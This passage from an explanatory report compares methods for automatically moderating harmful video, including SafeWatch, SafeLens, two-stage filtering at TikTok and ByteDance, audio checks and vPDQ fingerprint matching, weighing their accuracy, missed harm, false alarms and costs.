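Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2025), in *SafeWatch*, built a similar method into a video-language model with eight billion parameters, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Their system works in five steps:

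1. A small network divides the video into events that may contain unsafe behaviour, and the software samples one frame from each event.
2. An encoder turns every sampled frame into visual tokens.
3. The model processes the platform's written rules in separate sections, one for each category, such as violence or sexual content.
4. For each section, the model calculates how relevant every visual token is and keeps only the most relevant ones.
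5. The model describes the video, states which rules it breaks, and explains why.

Language models may give more weight to rules that come late in a long document. SafeWatch avoids this by processing the document's sections in parallel and treating each as equally far from the video. This also reduces computation. Processing six sections of m tokens together takes about (6m)², or 36m², comparisons between tokens, while processing them separately takes 6m², a sixth as many.

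The fourth step, discarding visual tokens, saves more. The underlying model uses 256 tokens per frame, so 20 events would produce 5,120 visual tokens. Chen and colleagues found that discarding up to 90% of the tokens lowered accuracy by less than 1%. A platform could write longer rules or check more frames with the same number of tokens, but discarding tokens doesn't reveal harm in frames the software never sampled.

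The team also built SafeWatch-Bench, a collection of two million real and AI-generated videos covering six categories of harm. Several AI models discussed and labelled the videos, and people checked samples of the labels. The table gives average accuracy across the categories.

| Model | Real videos | Generated videos | Time per real video |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeWatch | 72.6% | 72.0% | 3.9 s |
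| GPT-4o | 43.4% | 44.8% | 6.3 s |
| InternVL2-8B, the model SafeWatch builds on | 29.1% | 34.2% | 4.3 s |

SafeWatch had an advantage here because it had trained on other videos from the same collection. Its lead over the best competing model was smaller on three categories absent from its training: 4.8 percentage points for children's safety, 0.9 for firearms and 11.2 for road accidents.

Taking one frame per event assumes that unsafe behaviour looks much the same throughout the event. If an event contains a quiet conversation and a sudden punch, the frame may show only the conversation. SafeWatch can relate frames from different events, but one frame can't show movement within an event. SafeWatch also receives no sound.

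### What has overtaken SafeWatch

*SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller system that did better on SafeWatch-Bench's generated videos. The system first runs a fast classifier on the internal calculations of a two-billion-parameter video-language model. If the classifier is at least 90% confident, the system accepts its verdict. Otherwise, another model writes a caption for every sampled frame, and the video-language model reasons through the frames, captions and classifier's scores before it answers.

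SafeLens reached an average accuracy of 76.7%, compared with 59.5% for SafeWatch and 59.1% for GPT-5.4. It took 1.76 seconds per video on average, although its slower stage alone took about five seconds. SafeWatch's developers had reported 72.0% accuracy. Its score is lower here probably in large part because Nahin and colleagues scored harmless videos as a separate category instead of including them in the harmful categories.

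SafeLens wrongly flags more harmless videos than SafeWatch, which the average does not show. It recognised only 79.5% of harmless videos as harmless, compared with 90.8% for SafeWatch. At those rates, SafeLens would flag about 205 of every 1,000 harmless uploads, more than twice as many as SafeWatch's 92. Its fast stage alone recognised 87.6%, so adding the slower reasoning caught more harm but also flagged more harmless videos.

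Nahin and colleagues also found wrong labels in SafeWatch's data, only 6.5% of which is public. They selected 48,000 videos from the public part for training. SafeLens still samples at most one frame per second, so the frames it reasons from often won't show harm that lasts half a second.

### A cheap first pass and a closer second look

SafeLens is one example of *two-stage checking*, in which a cheap check screens every video and a more expensive one examines those that look risky. If the first check costs c₁ per video, the second costs c₂, and the first sends on a share f of all videos, the average cost is:

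c₁ + f × c₂

The combined recall is r₁ × r₂, where r₁ is the share of harmful videos that the first check sends on and r₂ is the share of those that the second recognises. If the first check sends on 90% of harmful videos, the two checks together can't catch more than 90%, even if the second is perfect.

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage moderation system at TikTok. The first stage compares each new video with a bank of high-risk examples and passes those with similar content to the second stage, a video-language model. The first stage filtered out 97.5% of the traffic. In live tests on 12 kinds of violation, the number of automatic enforcement actions rose by 41% and precision improved by 19%. The team estimates that the system needs 1.5% of the computation required to run the large model on every video.

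The team did not publish the first check's recall. It tested the second check on 50,000 videos that the first had selected, so the test did not measure how much harm was in the other 97.5% of videos. The team acknowledges that the first check may miss harmful videos. New kinds of harm are a particular risk because they may not resemble any example in the bank.

*UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about a newer system at ByteDance. A video-language model with about seven billion parameters receives evenly spaced frames from every upload and writes a caption. A filter combines this output with the title, on-screen text and other signals, and sends risky videos to a smaller model, which approves each video or names the rule it breaks. Another version of the model can also use three similar cases from a bank of about 100,000 past violations.

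With the filter set so that 65% of the videos it selected were violations, it caught 78.2% of all violations, up from 72.3% without the captioning model. At that setting, the system would miss more than one violation in five even if its second stage were perfect. In simulations of the whole system, the view-weighted rate of missed violations fell from 0.255% to 0.146%, and the "overkill rate" fell from 35.4% to 22.3%. The team does not define "overkill rate", but it appears to be the share of enforcement actions that were mistaken.

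Neither company published how many hours its reviewers worked. But the results for UNIVID's second stage give an idea of how many mistakes reviewers might have to correct. The table converts those results to counts per million videos, assuming that the reported "violation rate" is the share of videos the stage marks as violations.

| Second stage | Marked as violations | Correct | Mistaken | Previously missed violations caught |
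|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | 13,800 | 10,490 | 3,310 | 39.3% |
| New model | 13,400 | 11,440 | 1,960 | 51.1% |
| New model with past cases | 14,800 | 11,590 | 3,210 | 53.6% |

The new model made fewer mistakes and caught more violations. Adding past cases caught about 150 more violations per million videos but produced about 1,250 more mistakes, which would take reviewers about 21 hours to check at a minute each. This might be worthwhile if the extra violations were severe or in popular videos, but the averages don't measure severity or popularity.

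The captioning model costs $180 per million videos to run, compared with $3,444 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. ByteDance can therefore use it on every upload, whereas TikTok's earlier system used its large model on only 2.5% of them. Smaller platforms may not need a cheap first pass. *VLM as Policy* (2025) describes a seven-billion-parameter moderator that the Chinese video platform Kuaishou ran on about 600,000 candidate uploads a day. At ByteDance's cost per video, that would cost $108 a day.

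But captions can leave out harm. ByteDance limits them to 150 words, and in the team's tests they mentioned only 54.3% of the events that broke a rule. The filter's other signals can make up for some of these omissions. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the system may miss harm confined to a single frame if the software doesn't select that frame.

Some systems send a video to the next stage, or to a person, when a model is unsure. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) studies when an AI moderator should hand over to a human reviewer. Some of the models it covers received key frames instead of the video file. A model can be correctly confident that those frames are harmless when the harm lies between them, so its confidence does not protect against missing harm that the sampled frames don't show. Agentic processing has the same weakness, because the model inspects a part of the video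 closely only if something leads it there.

### Models that read whole segments

A model can detect order-dependent harm only if it receives several frames together and in order. A platform could divide each video into overlapping windows and pass them to a video-language model. If each window lasts W seconds and a new one starts every S seconds, any harmful sequence of up to W − S seconds fits entirely within at least one window. For example, ten-second windows that start every five seconds would capture every sequence of up to five seconds in full.

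The overlap nearly doubles the computation, because the model processes almost every frame twice. At five frames per second and Gemini's low resolution, a ten-minute video would need nearly 400,000 picture tokens instead of 198,000. False alarms also add up across the video's 119 windows. A model that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless windows would flag about 11% of harmless ten-minute videos if its errors were independent.

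Windows don't help when pieces of evidence are far apart in the video. The shopkeeper's face and the pistol a minute later would fall in different windows, so the platform would also need a model that receives frames from the whole video. Runway's final check serves a similar purpose by examining the complete clip after the live checks finish.

These models can reduce misses but not eliminate them. The order-aware detector in *The Temporal Moderation Gap* was far from perfect, even in a test that favoured it. A specialised detector that measures every frame is a better choice than a general model for detecting flashing.

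### Separate checks of the sound

A platform can check the soundtrack without changing how it samples frames. One tool transcribes the speech and classifies the text, a second detects sounds such as screams and gunfire, and a third checks for known songs and speeches. If the platform flags a video when any of the three finds a problem, their false alarms add up. If each tool wrongly flagged 2% of harmless videos and their errors were independent, together they would flag about 6% of harmless videos.

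Detecting harm that arises only from pairing a sound with a picture, such as the circus tune at the funeral, still requires a model that receives both. In *OmniGuard*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on over 210,000 examples to check text, images, video and sound. Their tests of mixed inputs paired text with images, video or sound, but not video with its own soundtrack, so the tests don't show whether the model would catch the circus tune.

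OmniGuard also shows why a platform should test such models on its own uploads. Zhu and colleagues report leading results on video, but *Omni-UBench* found that OmniGuard caught only 8% of unsafe videos from a collection it had not trained on.

### Matching fingerprints of known videos

Once a platform has identified a harmful video, it can search for copies instead of judging each one from the beginning. This would suit the hundreds of recordings of Perez Hilton's livestream that LBC found on TikTok. One common matching tool, Facebook's vPDQ, samples frames too. PyPI's *Python bindings for Facebook VPDQ hash*, the tool's page in a public library of Python software, explains the method:

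1. The software takes frames at a regular interval, such as one per second.
2. It converts each frame into a 256-bit fingerprint that changes little when the picture changes slightly.
3. It leaves out frames with too little detail for reliable matching.
4. It compares the upload's fingerprints with those of a known video and counts two as a match if they differ in no more than, for example, 31 bits. Unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits on average.
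5. It calculates what share of each video's frames found a match, and reports a copy if both shares reach their thresholds.

The documentation's example thresholds require 80% of the known video's frames to match and 0% of the upload's. The 0% threshold lets the software find a known clip inside a longer video. If somebody edits a ten-second harmful clip into a ten-minute cartoon, nearly all of the clip's frames will match, but only about 1.7% of the upload's will. This works only if the platform stored the clip by itself. If it stored the whole cartoon where it first found the clip, a different cartoon with the same clip would match only about 1.7% of the stored frames and would pass.

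The coverage formula applies here as well, because a clip that falls between two sampled frames leaves the software nothing to match.

vPDQ ignores frame order and treats each video as an unordered "bag of hashes". It can therefore recognise a copy even if its scenes are in a different order, but it can't distinguish the poolside rescue from the same footage played backwards. It also ignores sound, so a platform would need a separate fingerprint of the recording to find a terrorist's speech over new baby photos.

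Facebook's other tool, TMK+PDQF, converts videos to 15 frames per second and combines the frames' fingerprints into a single fixed-length fingerprint that includes timing information. It is designed to find complete copies of the same length and can search a large collection quickly. vPDQ is better at finding excerpts but needs more comparisons. Without an index, matching a ten-minute upload against 100,000 known one-minute videos at one frame per second would take 3.6 billion comparisons. The Tech Coalition's *PHVSpec* offers a benchmark for comparing such systems and is designed to let other organisations repeat the tests.

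Fingerprints can't identify new material, so a user report, a reviewer or another check has to find the first copy. Copies posted before then may already have reached viewers.

### The remedies compared

The table shows what each remedy adds to a check that samples frames and applies the maximum rule. "Fixed" means the remedy removes that cause of misses, though the checker may still fail to recognise harm that reaches it.

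| Remedy | Harm between sampled frames | Combined-frame harm | Harm from order or movement | Harm in the soundtrack | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denser sampling | Fixed, if the interval is no longer than the harm | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | More frame checks; more false alarms or a higher threshold |
| A frame from every shot | Reduced | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Decoding the whole video; less predictable bills |
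| Cheap first pass, then close inspection | Reduced, if the first pass sends the video on | Reduced, if the second model reads frames together | Reduced, if the second model uses frame order | Reduced, if both stages use the sound or transcript | Harm that the first pass discards gets no second check |
| Model that reads frames together and in order | Untouched at the same sampling interval | Reduced | Reduced | Untouched | More computing; false alarms in each window |
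| Flash detector on every frame | Untouched | Untouched | Reduced, for flashing only | Untouched | Decoding and measuring every frame |
| Transcript and text classifier | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Reduced, for speech only | Transcription; weak results in some languages |
| Model that receives pictures and sound together | Untouched at the same sampling interval | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | More computing; uneven results on unfamiliar videos |
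| Picture fingerprints | Reduced, for known videos | Reduced, for known videos | Reduced, for known videos | Reduced, for copies with the same pictures | Maintaining and searching the collection; no help with new material |
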